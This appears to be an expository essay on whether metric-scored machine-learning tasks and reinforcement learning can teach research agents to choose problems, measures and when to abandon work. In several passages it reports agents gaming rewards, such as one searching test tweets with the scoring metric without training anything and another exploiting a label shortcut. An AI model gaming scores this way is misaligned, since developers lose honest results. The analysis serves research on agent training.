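# Research judgment that metric-scored machine-learning tasks leave out

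## What a scored task decides before the agent starts

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a command line. AI companies and university groups test these agents, and sometimes train them, on machine-learning tasks that give the agent a problem, a dataset and a number to improve. This common format makes agents easy to compare, but it also takes away several decisions that human researchers make for themselves, such as which problem is worth working on and what would count as evidence on it. Research judgment, which many researchers call "research taste", is the ability to make those decisions well.

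People who build and study research agents disagree about how an agent could acquire research judgment. Some expect it to develop as a by-product of getting better at improving scores on given metrics. Others think it needs its own training signal, such as a reward, label or example that bears directly on the judgment. Much of the disagreement depends on how much a task with a given metric leaves for the agent to decide, which is easiest to see in a single task.

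### One task from AIRS-Bench

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks drawn from 17 machine-learning papers, each specified by a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one task, the problem is textual similarity, which means predicting how closely related two English sentences are in meaning. The dataset is SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), about 10,000 sentence pairs that Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues built for a competition and described in *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (2014). Ten people rated each pair on a five-point scale, and their average rating counts as the right answer. Two sentences that differ only in "a man" and "a person" got 4.9, while a sentence about a man jumping into an empty pool got 1.6 when paired with one saying that no biker is in the air.

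The metric is Spearman correlation. The scoring script ranks the test pairs once by the predicted score and once by the human rating, then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_{\text{predicted}}, R_{\text{human}})}{\sigma(R_{\text{predicted}})\,\sigma(R_{\text{human}})}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they have no consistent relation. Only the order matters, so a model isn't penalized if its predictions are all a full point too high. Xiang Huang and colleagues reached the best published score, 0.854, in 2024 by fine-tuning an existing language model, RoBERTa-large (training it further on the task's own data), with a new loss function.

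The agent receives a written description of the problem and the data, the training pairs with their ratings, the test pairs without ratings, and the text of the scoring script. It has 24 hours on one H200 (a data-center graphics chip) and can use a store of older pretrained models. It does not receive the figure 0.854, the method that produced it, or any working solution. It must submit a file with one prediction per test pair.

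How to get from the data to that file is up to the agent, and this is not trivial. The best run came from an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. It fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, added similarity scores from a third model that it left unchanged, and learned from the training data how much weight to give each of the three. The result was 0.89. (This was the best of many runs, and Lupidi and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the figure is no guide to what current agents can do.)

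The designers also decided how much an improvement is worth. To average over tasks with different metrics, they convert each raw score $s$ into a normalized score:

$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\text{worst}})}{\phi(s_{\text{published}})-\phi(s_{\text{worst}})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}\lvert s - s_{\text{perfect}}\rvert$$

Here $s_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst score that any agent got on the task, $s_{\text{published}}$ is the best published score and $s_{\text{perfect}}$ is the best possible one, which for Spearman correlation is 1. The published result counts as 1 and a failed run counts as 0. Because of the logarithm, going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the normalized score as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999. The step from 0.854 to 0.89 closes about a quarter of the remaining distance to a perfect score, though the raw gain is small.

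### Scored tasks in general, and the score as a reward

A metric-scored task, or scored task, consists of a problem statement, data, usually some starter code, and an automatic evaluation procedure that maps any submission to one number. *ResearchGym* (2026) represents a task as a triple $(\mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T}, g)$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is a folder of starter code, $\mathcal{T}$ describes the goal and constraints, and $g$ is a grader that takes the state of the agent's workspace and returns scores, one of which is primary.

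Task designers differ in how much they leave to the agent. AIRS-Bench supplies no baseline solution. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) supplies one, lets the agent edit only the folder that holds the method, and keeps the evaluation scripts read-only. *1GC-7RC* (2026) also locks the data preparation, and gives the agent 40 to 120 minutes to change only the training code.

The need for a number also limits which problems can become tasks. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) draws its 48 problems from published papers, and a candidate needed a well-defined metric to pass the first filter. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from competitions at machine-learning conferences and excluded, among others, those whose organizers judged entries qualitatively. A question that nobody yet knows how to score would pass neither selection.

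Once a task returns a number, a developer can use the number for training as well as for testing. In reinforcement learning the model attempts the same task many times, and each attempt earns a reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights so that whatever the model did in the better attempts becomes more likely and whatever it did in the worse ones becomes less likely. In its simplest form the change to the weights $\theta$ is

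$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is everything the model wrote and did in attempt $i$, $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the model would do exactly that, $r_i$ is the reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose three attempts at the similarity task score 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88. The average is 0.84, so the algorithm makes the third attempt more likely, makes the first less likely and ignores the second. Everything the model did in the third attempt gets the same push, the clever steps along with the pointless ones, and only over many attempts do the steps that really help stand out. The problem statement and the metric are part of what the model reads. They are not among the things it does, so the formula contains no term for having chosen them well or badly.

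*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes the evaluation of an agent's work as a "task-specific reward function". *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) automatically generates starter code and evaluation files to provide more such tasks for training.

### The same subject without a metric

A hypothetical researcher maintains the search function on a health charity's website. When a visitor types a question, the software returns the sentences from the archive that it computes to be closest in meaning. She notices that a question about whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy returns, side by side, one sentence that calls a medicine safe and another that calls the same medicine unsafe. She has six months and one graphics card, and nobody has given her a metric to improve.

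She could try to build a better general similarity model. She could ask whether existing models register negation at all, or whether people agree on what "similar" means when two sentences contradict each other. Or she could decide that the problem is a quirk of one website and work on something else. Choosing among these options is problem selection, which means deciding which question is worth working on before anyone knows its answer. *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) plots candidate problems by feasibility and interest, and describes a rule in Alon's laboratory that new members do not commit to a problem for at least three months. Under that rule, half her time would pass before she started the project.

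Suppose she settles on negation. She must then choose a measure, meaning the observable quantity, dataset and threshold that will count as evidence on the question. SICK's human ratings, the obvious candidate, would mislead her because Marelli and colleagues asked people how *related* two sentences are, and a sentence and its denial are closely related. One pair, with an average rating of 3.6, consists of a sentence about boys playing outdoors near a smiling man and a sentence denying that any boy is playing or any man smiling. Of the 712 contradictory pairs in the test set, 653 fall in the upper half of the scale. The charity needs a model that pushes contradictory sentences far apart, but doing so would probably lower the model's correlation with the SICK ratings. She might do better to count how often a contradictory sentence appears in the first ten search results, but she would then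 have to find someone to label the contradictions and decide how many are too many.

People who agree on the data can still disagree on the measure. In 2014 the organizers ranked the competing systems by Pearson correlation on the ratings themselves, and a system called ECNU won with 0.828 against 0.827 for The Meaning Factory. The Meaning Factory leads 0.772 to 0.769 by Spearman correlation, which AIRS-Bench uses. The gaps are far too small to show which system was better, but first place depended on the measure the organizers had chosen before any system ran.

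In the third month she trains a model to detect contradictions, using SICK's second set of labels, which mark each pair as contradiction, entailment or neutral. The model does well. As a routine check she also runs a crude script that only looks for words like "no" and "not". She expects it to fail, but it does almost as well as the model. A surprising result like this may show an error or a discovery. (The script has a real counterpart. One team in the 2014 competition found that the presence of negative words alone picks out 86.4% of the contradictory pairs.) She may have a bug in her evaluation code. Or the people who built the dataset may have produced most of the contradictions by inserting a "not", in which case her model has perhaps learned very little about meaning. Finding out will take a week or two and may come to nothing. She has to decide whether the result is odd enough to justify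 that time, and deciding well won't raise any score.

By the fifth month, she has spent eight weeks on a training method meant to keep contradictory sentences apart. The gains are small and mostly vanish on sentences outside SICK. She can give the method another two weeks, try a different one, or drop the question. Abandonment means stopping work on a direction because further effort is better spent elsewhere. Chris Olah, who wrote a set of self-test questions for researchers called *Research Taste Exercises*, lists over-attachment to one direction first among the ways research taste fails. He also remarks that many researchers ended up on their current problem more through circumstance than considered choice.

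### Which decisions survive in a scored task

Compared with this project, the AIRS-Bench task removes two decisions entirely, because Lupidi and colleagues chose both the problem and the final measure. They chose a different problem from the same data for a separate task in the benchmark, which uses SICK's contradiction and entailment labels and scores accuracy. If an agent correctly concluded that correlation with relatedness ratings is the wrong test for a search engine, it could not act on this, because the script would still compute Spearman correlation.

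The other decisions remain, but they are smaller. The agent still faces experiment choice, which means deciding which experiment to run next once the problem and the score are fixed. How much of this the language model does depends on the surrounding software. In one of the two set-ups that Lupidi and colleagues used, the model writes, repairs and improves programs, while a search algorithm picks which earlier program to build on. In the other, the model works in a single line of reasoning and makes that choice itself.

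An agent can give up one approach for another, for example when a model trains badly, but it cannot abandon the problem of textual similarity. Neither set-up lets it stop before the 24 hours are over, and the second instructs it to keep experimenting after it has a working solution and keep improving after each submission.

Surprising results matter to the agent too, but for a narrower reason than they did to the researcher. The agent never sees its test score during the run, so it has to write its own validation code, which leaves it a little choice of measure, and estimate its performance on data it holds back. If its estimate jumps to 0.99, some of the right answers have probably leaked into the training data, and an agent that investigates will end up with a better submission than one that accepts the number. But the agent has this incentive only when the problem would lower its final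 score. In the 2014 competition, The Meaning Factory submitted an extra run that exploited the order of the sentences' identification numbers, which has nothing to do with their meaning. It reached a Pearson correlation of 0.842, above the winning 0.828. The team used research judgment in not making that run its main entry, whereas a reward computed from the correlation would have encouraged it to do so.

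Writers on research taste make roughly this division between strategic taste, which concerns what to work on, and tactical taste, which concerns how to work on it. A scored task mostly removes the strategic part and keeps the tactical part. The match is inexact because the task's designers also choose the measure, which looks like a tactical decision since it comes after choosing the problem. Abandonment can also be either tactical, as when a researcher drops a training method, or strategic, as when they drop the question.

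*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It measures how well a model does the last two when the problem is fixed and a scoring script judges the outcome. Interpreting a result then means working out what to try next to raise the score. If the charity researcher had been working on such a task, her discovery about the word "not" would have counted only as far as it improved her submission, and dropping her method to study the dataset would have earned no credit.

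## The case that scored tasks leave judgment untrained

A scored task would not have rewarded the charity researcher for her best decisions, and people who doubt that such tasks can teach research judgment base their case on this. A reward can reinforce only choices the model made, and in a scored task the model doesn't choose the problem or the final measure.

Several recent papers hold some version of this view. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers used tasks with checkable outcomes to train it for research, warns that a model may improve at its training tasks "without becoming better at developing its successor". *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) says that reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers is difficult to apply to judging science or coming up with ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues,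 2026) says that agents can't "hill-climb" their way into choosing hypotheses. The strongest reason to believe these claims comes from the training algorithm.

### What the gradient contains

Write one attempt at a task as a record $\tau$. It starts with the assigned task $x$ and then alternates between the model's actions $a_t$ (reasoning, code, commands) and the computer's responses $o_t$ (program output, error messages). The probability of the whole record is a product:

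$$P_\theta(\tau) = D(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,C(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the probability that the developer's software assigns task $x$. The history $h_t$ is the task plus everything that has happened since. $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ after that history, and $C$ is the probability that the computer responds with $o_t$.

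Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average of the reward $R(\tau)$ over all the records the model might produce. Since $\nabla_\theta P_\theta = P_\theta\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ (the direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest) is the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of separate terms for $D$, for $\pi_\theta$ and for $C$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, so the other terms have a gradient of zero, which leaves

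$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

*Part 3*, a chapter on policy gradients in OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning, drops the environment's terms at the same step. The idea is much older. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, traced the randomness in a reward to the environment's choice of input, the network's choice of output and the environment's choice of reward. His update rule gives credit only for the network's output. The model gets no credit or blame for the task $x$, though $x$ still affects training because it is part of every history and so determines which skills the model practices.

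Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train agents on machine-learning tasks. Running an agent's code on an ordinary task took over three minutes on average, which is too slow for the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. So they had language models write small artificial tasks with 50 to 200 data points each, which cut the average to about 14 seconds. One model chose an application, such as grading road damage in photographs, and a hidden rule linking the photographs to the grades. Other models generated the data, chose the metric and wrote the instructions.

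Language models other than the one being trained chose the problems and the measures. An automatic check kept a task if its performance thresholds were in a consistent order and the hardest one was better than a dummy submission's score. The check did not test whether anyone would want the problem solved.

The model in training then had up to 20 turns per task. It could earn 0.1 for formatting its reasoning properly, 0.3 for a valid file of predictions and up to 0.6 for passing the thresholds. Zhou and colleagues computed the gradient only over text the model had written, masking the task description and program output. The training worked for what the reward covered. The largest of their three models reached medal level in 6 of 22 real competitions that were new to it, up from 3.

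### Two problems and one reward

Suppose a field has two open problems. Solving A is worth 1 to the field and solving B is worth 10, but the training tasks always assign A. Let $q$ be the probability that a model would pick B if it had the choice, and suppose it gets 60% of the way to a solution on either problem. If the model could choose, and its reward were the value of its work, its expected reward would be

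$$J_{\text{open}} = 0.6\,\big[(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot 10\big] = 0.6 + 5.4\,q.$$

A model with $q=0.05$ would earn 0.87 on average and one with $q=0.95$ would earn 5.73, so training would push $q$ upward. When the task is always A, both models earn 0.6, and the slope of average reward with respect to $q$ is 0 instead of 5.4. More training on A doesn't help, because models that differ only in $q$ behave identically on it.

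The preference might still leak into what a model writes. Say it sometimes opens its reasoning with a remark that B would be a better use of its time. The remark is an action, so it does have a term in the gradient. But if it makes no difference to the score, the term averages out to nothing, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0:

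$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=0$$

Lucky attempts reinforce the remark and unlucky ones weaken it, by the same amount on average. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, there is no update. *AceGRPO* (2026) addresses that problem by choosing tasks that suit the agent's current ability, but this wouldn't help here, because the scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to the remark. If the model expands the remark into a page of argument that uses up turns, its score falls and it learns to stop arguing.

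Letting the model choose between A and B would not be enough either. Scored tasks tend to have their own scales, so a full solution to A and a full solution to B might both count as 1. If B is harder and the model gets 0.6 on A and 0.3 on B, training will teach it to pick A. The reward has to include the factor of ten, so somebody has to estimate it first.

### How far the argument reaches

The example fits problem selection exactly, and it also applies to choosing the final measure. The agent chooses its own validation score, and because a misleading score will lead it to submit the wrong model, training can teach it to find measures that predict a given metric. But the charity researcher needed a measure that predicts whether visitors get safe answers about medicines, and she had no given metric to check it against.

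For surprising results the argument is weaker, because investigating one is an action, and training reinforces it if it tends to raise the final score. (An investigation that needs a long computation may not count at all. Zhou and colleagues left out of the update any attempt whose code exceeded the time limit, which was 90 seconds per step.)

However, the response that raises the score can be the wrong one for a researcher. In the road-damage example, the proportion of edge pixels in an image, together with some added blur, completely determines the damage grade. An agent that notices this can ignore the roads, compute one number per image and score very well. A researcher who noticed the same thing in real photographs should suspect a problem with the labels. Scored training therefore gives some practice at spotting oddities, but in this case it rewards the agent for exploiting the oddity.

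Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to drop a failing method early, but not to drop the whole problem. *ML-AutoResearch* scores each run by its best submission, so ending a run sooner can't raise its score, even on tasks where stopping would have been sensible. GPT-5 made up to 256 attempts at each of the paper's 555 tasks, and on 195 of them it never improved on the starter solution.

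That project trains a smaller model to imitate GPT-5's actions. It has the same gap, because the training objective sums the log-probabilities of the actions given the task and has no term for the task itself. One of the project's filters also keeps only runs that beat the starter solution, so a run that wisely gave up on one of those 195 tasks could not have become a training example.

A developer could encourage an agent to stop sooner by penalizing it for computing time. The agent would then learn to weigh further work on its task against a fixed penalty. A researcher has to weigh further work against the other questions she could be working on, and estimating the value of those questions itself takes research judgment.

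### Side effects on decisions that earn no reward

In the two-problem example, training on A leaves $q$ alone only if the weights that determine $q$ do nothing else. In a real language model the same weights contribute to many different behaviors, so an update that makes the model better at A may also change what it would choose. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give an approximate formula for such side effects. Let $x_j$ be the log-odds of a decision $j$, meaning the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. One training step changes it by about

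$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta\sum_i P_i\,\langle\nabla_\theta x_i,\nabla_\theta x_j\rangle.$$

The sum runs over the training items $i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_i$ is how strongly, and in which direction, the rewards push the decision on item $i$. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how much the weight changes that move decision $i$ also move decision $j$. Decision $j$ need not occur in training, and it stays the same only if the terms add up to zero.

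Bottman and Oblomkov show how large the effect can be, using a small code model that judges whether Python programs are correct. The model earned a reward for answering "buggy" if it supplied an input on which the program failed, and a smaller, unchecked reward for answering "correct". When they trained it on buggy programs only, the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to 0% within 30 steps. This was a single run with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the trained and untrained decisions were the same question about different programs. Tuning a classifier and choosing a research problem are probably much less closely related.

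In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied whether models can judge if a question is answerable, a judgment closer to a researcher's. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as problems missing a necessary number. All four declined to answer much less often than before training. Three declined at most 9% of the questions in any of the three test sets, and the fourth declined at most 16%.

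Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In three of the four models, refusal rates rose to between 70% and 99%, while accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by a few points. The smallest model still answered nearly all the unanswerable math problems. Refusal rates also rose on factual questions, although all the training was on math. This is good evidence that a judgment can transfer from one subject to another, but it isn't evidence of emergence, because the training rewarded the judgment directly.

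Scored tasks look more like the training without unanswerable problems. They all have a metric to improve, and the reward that Zhou and colleagues used gives an agent 0.3 for any valid submission, which it forgoes if it submits nothing. A model trained this way might learn to treat every question as worth attempting. This is an argument by analogy, and neither team tested for the effect.

Training can also shift a model's confidence when the reward ignores it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on math with a reward only for correct answers improved its accuracy, but also raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it overconfident in its wrong answers. A similar shift could harm a research agent's work, because recognizing a surprising result depends on having held an expectation with about the right confidence.

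The largest model that Zhou and colleagues trained also improved under agent software it had never used in training. With one such program, its score against human competitors on a separate set of 62 tasks rose from 29.1 to 38.6, and with another it rose only from 26.0 to 28.7. These tasks still supplied the problem and the metric, so the gains don't show whether the model got better at choosing either.

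The policy gradient doesn't determine whether such effects improve or worsen problem selection. $q$ will rise if the habits that raise scores on A also incline the model toward ambitious problems, and fall if they are habits of collecting quick, safe gains. The reward for a given performance on A is the same either way, so training would not correct a fall in $q$.

### Judgment learned from published papers

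Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. Before it comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including many scientific papers. This is the basis of a serious objection, because the problem and the measure are part of a paper's text. Roughly, the log-probability that the model learns to raise splits into

$$\log p(\text{paper}) = \log p(\text{problem}) + \log p(\text{measure}\mid\text{problem}) + \log p(\text{rest}\mid\text{problem, measure}),$$

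so the decisions that are missing from the policy gradient have terms here. A model could have acquired research judgment from papers before it saw its first scored task, and reinforcement learning would then only need to leave that judgment intact.

The usual reply is that published papers mostly omit dead ends and rejected questions. *ML-AutoResearch* asserts, without measuring it, that finished papers and code repositories leave out failed experiments, debugging and incremental reasoning. The charity researcher's paper would probably open with the finding that the word "not" is enough to identify most of the contradictions in SICK. It might include a sentence about her eight weeks on a training method, but it would omit the questions she decided against at the start. Papers from Alon's laboratory would likewise show little of the three months that new members spend considering problems.

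Research judgment requires comparing problems. If the literature contains nine papers on problem A for every paper on problem B, a model that predicts papers well will propose A nine times as often, even if B is worth ten times as much. The model can do better than copy these frequencies, because papers also include arguments for their problems and review articles identify the results that mattered. But its training data rarely includes the alternatives that good researchers rejected, or their reasons for rejecting them.

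The record covers the choice of measures better, because papers often defend their metric and later papers criticize it. It covers abandoned questions least, since a researcher who drops a question usually writes no paper about it. Some of this material reaches the web, for example in papers on negative results, essays such as Olah's exercises, and the reviews that some conferences publish for rejected papers. Developers could collect more of it. The reply therefore answers only part of the objection.

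Any judgment a model gets from pretraining also has to survive later training. The models that Shi and colleagues trained mostly lost the ability to decline unanswerable questions. The algorithm that Zhou and colleagues used penalizes drifting too far from the starting model. This penalty might protect such abilities, but it compares the two models only on their responses to assigned tasks. A model could keep its old habits on problem A while its preference between A and B changed.

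The argument therefore shows only that a reward computed from a fixed problem and a fixed metric gives no direct training in choosing either. The model may still have picked up the skill from text or as a side effect. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team as Kirgis, expresses doubt that hill climbing on verifiable tasks will lead to broad self-improvement in AI, but leaves open how quickly more targeted training could overcome the agents' lack of judgment. A model that scores well after training on assigned problems may be good or bad at choosing its own, and finding out requires a test in which it has to choose the problem.

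## The case that judgment emerges from pursuing a given score

An agent gets no credit for choosing a problem that was assigned to it, but it may still need something like research judgment to solve that problem well. People who find this convincing expect judgment to emerge, meaning that it improves without being rewarded directly, because it helps the agent earn the reward that developers set. They draw on an old argument by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, that open problems and well-defined ones take the same kind of thinking. They also cite a more recent claim that pursuing a single reward can produce whatever abilities the pursuit requires.

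### Simon on problems without a clear definition

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, began with six requirements that people had proposed for calling a problem well structured. There must be a definite test for a solution, and a machine must be able to carry it out. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between, the possible moves between states, and any knowledge it might gain along the way. If the problem involves the outside world, the representation must accurately predict how the world will respond. All of this must take only a feasible amount of computing.

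Even the standard examples fail some of these requirements. A machine can check a proof in formal logic, but a person looking for the proof may use an analogy or reason about the logic from outside, and nobody can list such resources in advance. In chess the best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program looks for the move that maximizes a rough estimate of its chances. Choosing a single move this way is a fairly well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is an ill-structured one because the opponent's replies keep changing what the player has to work out.

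Simon concluded that problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. He saw no real boundary between the two kinds and no reason to think that solving ill-structured ones requires a new type of process.

The similarity task from AIRS-Bench has a definite test, the script that computes the Spearman correlation, but it meets the other requirements poorly. Nobody could list in advance all the programs an agent might write or the pretrained models it might combine, and the agent's own validation score predicts the test score only roughly. An agent that does well on the task has therefore handled much of what makes research open-ended. The charity researcher doesn't have even a definite test, but on Simon's account that only puts her further along the same scale.

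Problems can stay hard after they have been structured, as machine-learning competitions do after the organizers have fixed the data and the metric. Simon saw some merit in the view that the real work lies in structuring, since people spend much of their effort on it and only a fraction on solving problems afterward. But he and Allen Newell had already argued that structuring can't be the only hard part, because then a person who faced several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one difficult.

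Simon's argument, though, is about which processes are sufficient, and it doesn't explain how a solver acquires them. His example of a problem near the ill-structured end was designing a house. Even if architects and chess players think in the same way, years of chess won't teach anyone to design houses. The case that judgment emerges from pursuing a score therefore also needs a claim about how solvers learn.

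### One reward and many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that an agent's perception, planning and other mental abilities can all be explained as ways of getting as much reward as possible from its surroundings. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the place, even though it gets no separate reward for remembering. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise benefit from understanding conversation, because what people say helps it predict the next mess.

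Silver and colleagues expect the same abilities to arise from many different rewards, as long as the environment is rich enough to require them. They explicitly distinguish this from the much weaker point that a developer can produce almost any single behavior with a reward designed for it. If they are right, the exact metric on a scored task shouldn't matter much, and a reward for Spearman correlation could build some of the same skills as a reward for accuracy.

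The main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, local shapes and endgames as separate abilities with separate objectives. AlphaZero found new openings and learned to play safe when it was ahead. Playing safe requires judging when to stop taking risks, and that judgment emerged only because it helps to win games.

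Critics say the general hypothesis is hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it too vague to mean much and says that Silver and colleagues repeat their thesis where they should offer specific evidence. Course slides from McGill University describe their paper as a thought experiment. AlphaZero is real evidence for the hypothesis, but in Go the score is also the goal, so a player never has to ask whether winning is the right thing to measure. The charity researcher had to ask that about the SICK ratings.

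Under the hypothesis, reward produces an ability only where the environment requires it, so research judgment should emerge only if scored tasks can't be done well without it.

### The small decisions inside a long task

An agent with 24 hours to improve a similarity model has to decide which of the model's weaknesses to work on, what to measure along the way, and when to give up on an approach. These are small versions of choosing a research problem, choosing a measure, and abandoning a line of work. Because the agent makes these decisions itself, training on the final score can reinforce them.

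Suppose an agent has a budget of 40 GPU-hours and needs one research direction to work out. Each direction works with probability 0.2 and takes 20 hours to complete, but the first 4 hours already reveal whether it will work. An agent that completes every direction it starts can try two. An agent that drops failures after 4 hours can try six, since five failures use up 20 hours and leave 20 for the last direction. Their chances of success are

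$$1-0.8^2 = 0.36 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.8^6 \approx 0.74.$$

Better timing doubles the success rate, although both agents have equally good ideas and carry them out equally well.

It's worth checking whether training could discover this. Let $d$ be the probability that the agent drops a direction once it can see that the direction has failed. Working through the possible sequences gives a success rate of about

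$$S(d) = 0.36 + 0.128\,d^2 + 0.102\,d^3 + 0.082\,d^4 + 0.066\,d^5.$$

This rises with $d$ over the whole range from 0 to 1, so reinforcement learning on the final score would push the agent toward dropping failures. The preference $q$ between problems A and B had no effect on the reward.

However, training only weakly reinforces dropping failures when the agent rarely does it. The success rate has no linear term in $d$, because dropping one failure saves 16 hours, which isn't enough to try an extra direction unless the agent drops the next failure too. An agent that drops one failure in ten succeeds 36.1% of the time, barely more than one that never drops any. An agent that drops half of them still succeeds only 41% of the time. In this example, whether judgment emerges depends on the model having some of the habit before training starts.

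The same score also pays for choosing good directions. If the agent learns to recognize directions that work with probability 0.3, its success rate with early dropping goes from 74% to 88%. And it pays for a good interim measure, because the first 4 hours reveal something only to an agent that looks at the right quantity. (Early results are rarely as reliable as this, which makes the decision to drop a direction much harder in practice.)

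In all of this, someone else chose the problem. A defender of emergence can reply by proposing a broader score. Suppose the charity rewarded its researcher for reducing the number of visitors who see a misleading answer over the following year. Working on negation and counting contradictions among the first ten search results would then be two of many possible steps toward a given score. Silver and colleagues allow for such rewards, including human ratings for goals that people recognize only when they see them.

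Reinforcement learning compares many attempts, but one attempt at such a task takes a year. Silver and colleagues say that an agent can't learn over very long streams of experience without intermediate feedback. Someone therefore also has to choose how to measure progress after a month. Scoring larger tasks would make it possible to train problem selection, but the developer would still be making part of the researcher's decision by choosing the intermediate measure.

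### Training and testing on the same task

Experiments so far have used much shorter tasks. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. They chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, since otherwise it would have had nothing to learn from. They trained the model on each task separately, for one to three days.

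In each attempt the model wrote a plan and a program, and its reward was the program's score on the test data. A program that didn't run to the end earned a little credit for steps such as loading the data. In half the attempts the model received one of its earlier programs with its output and had to improve it. This led to better final results on 10 of the 12 tasks.

After training, the small model's best of 128 attempts beat much larger models on 8 of the 12 tasks. The larger models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which worked on each task for 24 or 100 hours with standard agent software. On a leaf-classification task, the small model reached an error (log loss) of 0.124, against 0.436 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did clearly worse on a task about matching phrases in patents, scoring 0.527 against 0.805.

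This shows that a weak model can learn a great deal about one problem from a score. The comparison favors the trained model, though, because it was tested on the tasks it had trained on for days, using the same score that had been its reward. Yang and colleagues leave generalization to new tasks for future research.

They also describe the model picking up a research habit for the wrong reason. On one text-classification task it settled on logistic regression, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods did better. The cause was the timing of the updates. Many attempts ran in parallel, and the training software used each result as soon as it arrived. If a program $x$ takes time $\Delta t_x$ to run and the model writes it with probability $\pi(x)$, then in a training period of length $T$ the number of results from $x$ is about

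$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}.$$

If the model is equally likely to write either one, a 1-second program therefore produces a hundred times as many updates as a 100-second program. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. The model then found slower and better methods such as gradient boosting, though its programs still tended to get faster over time. Before the correction, it had in effect learned to prefer fast experiments, even though the final score did not reward speed.

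In another task, the model had to pick out the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. It wrote code for the word-overlap metric and used it to search the test tweets for the best phrase, without training anything. A researcher would gain little from this, but the reward did not distinguish it from real progress.

### What happens to the variety of ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, gave a model more freedom in what to try. In one task, the model proposed ways to train a small language model to a lower error within 25 minutes. In the other, it proposed improvements to a reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, only described its ideas in words, and a separate system turned each idea into code, ran it and returned the score, or zero if the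 code failed.

In each round of training, the model wrote 128 ideas for the first problem or 256 for the second. On the math problem, where the reward was accuracy, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. On the language-model problem, where the reward was 1 divided by the error, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Even the improved averages were lower than the rewards the unmodified starting code would have received (0.480 and about 0.307), partly because so many ideas failed to run.

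The ideas also became much less varied. At the start of training, 51 of the 128 ideas for the language-model problem were one of two stock suggestions, either swapping one kind of normalization layer for another or averaging the model's weights during training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning also became shorter. Early in training, the ideas that followed the longest reasoning failed to run more often than the rest, and Si and colleagues suspect this was because they were more complex.

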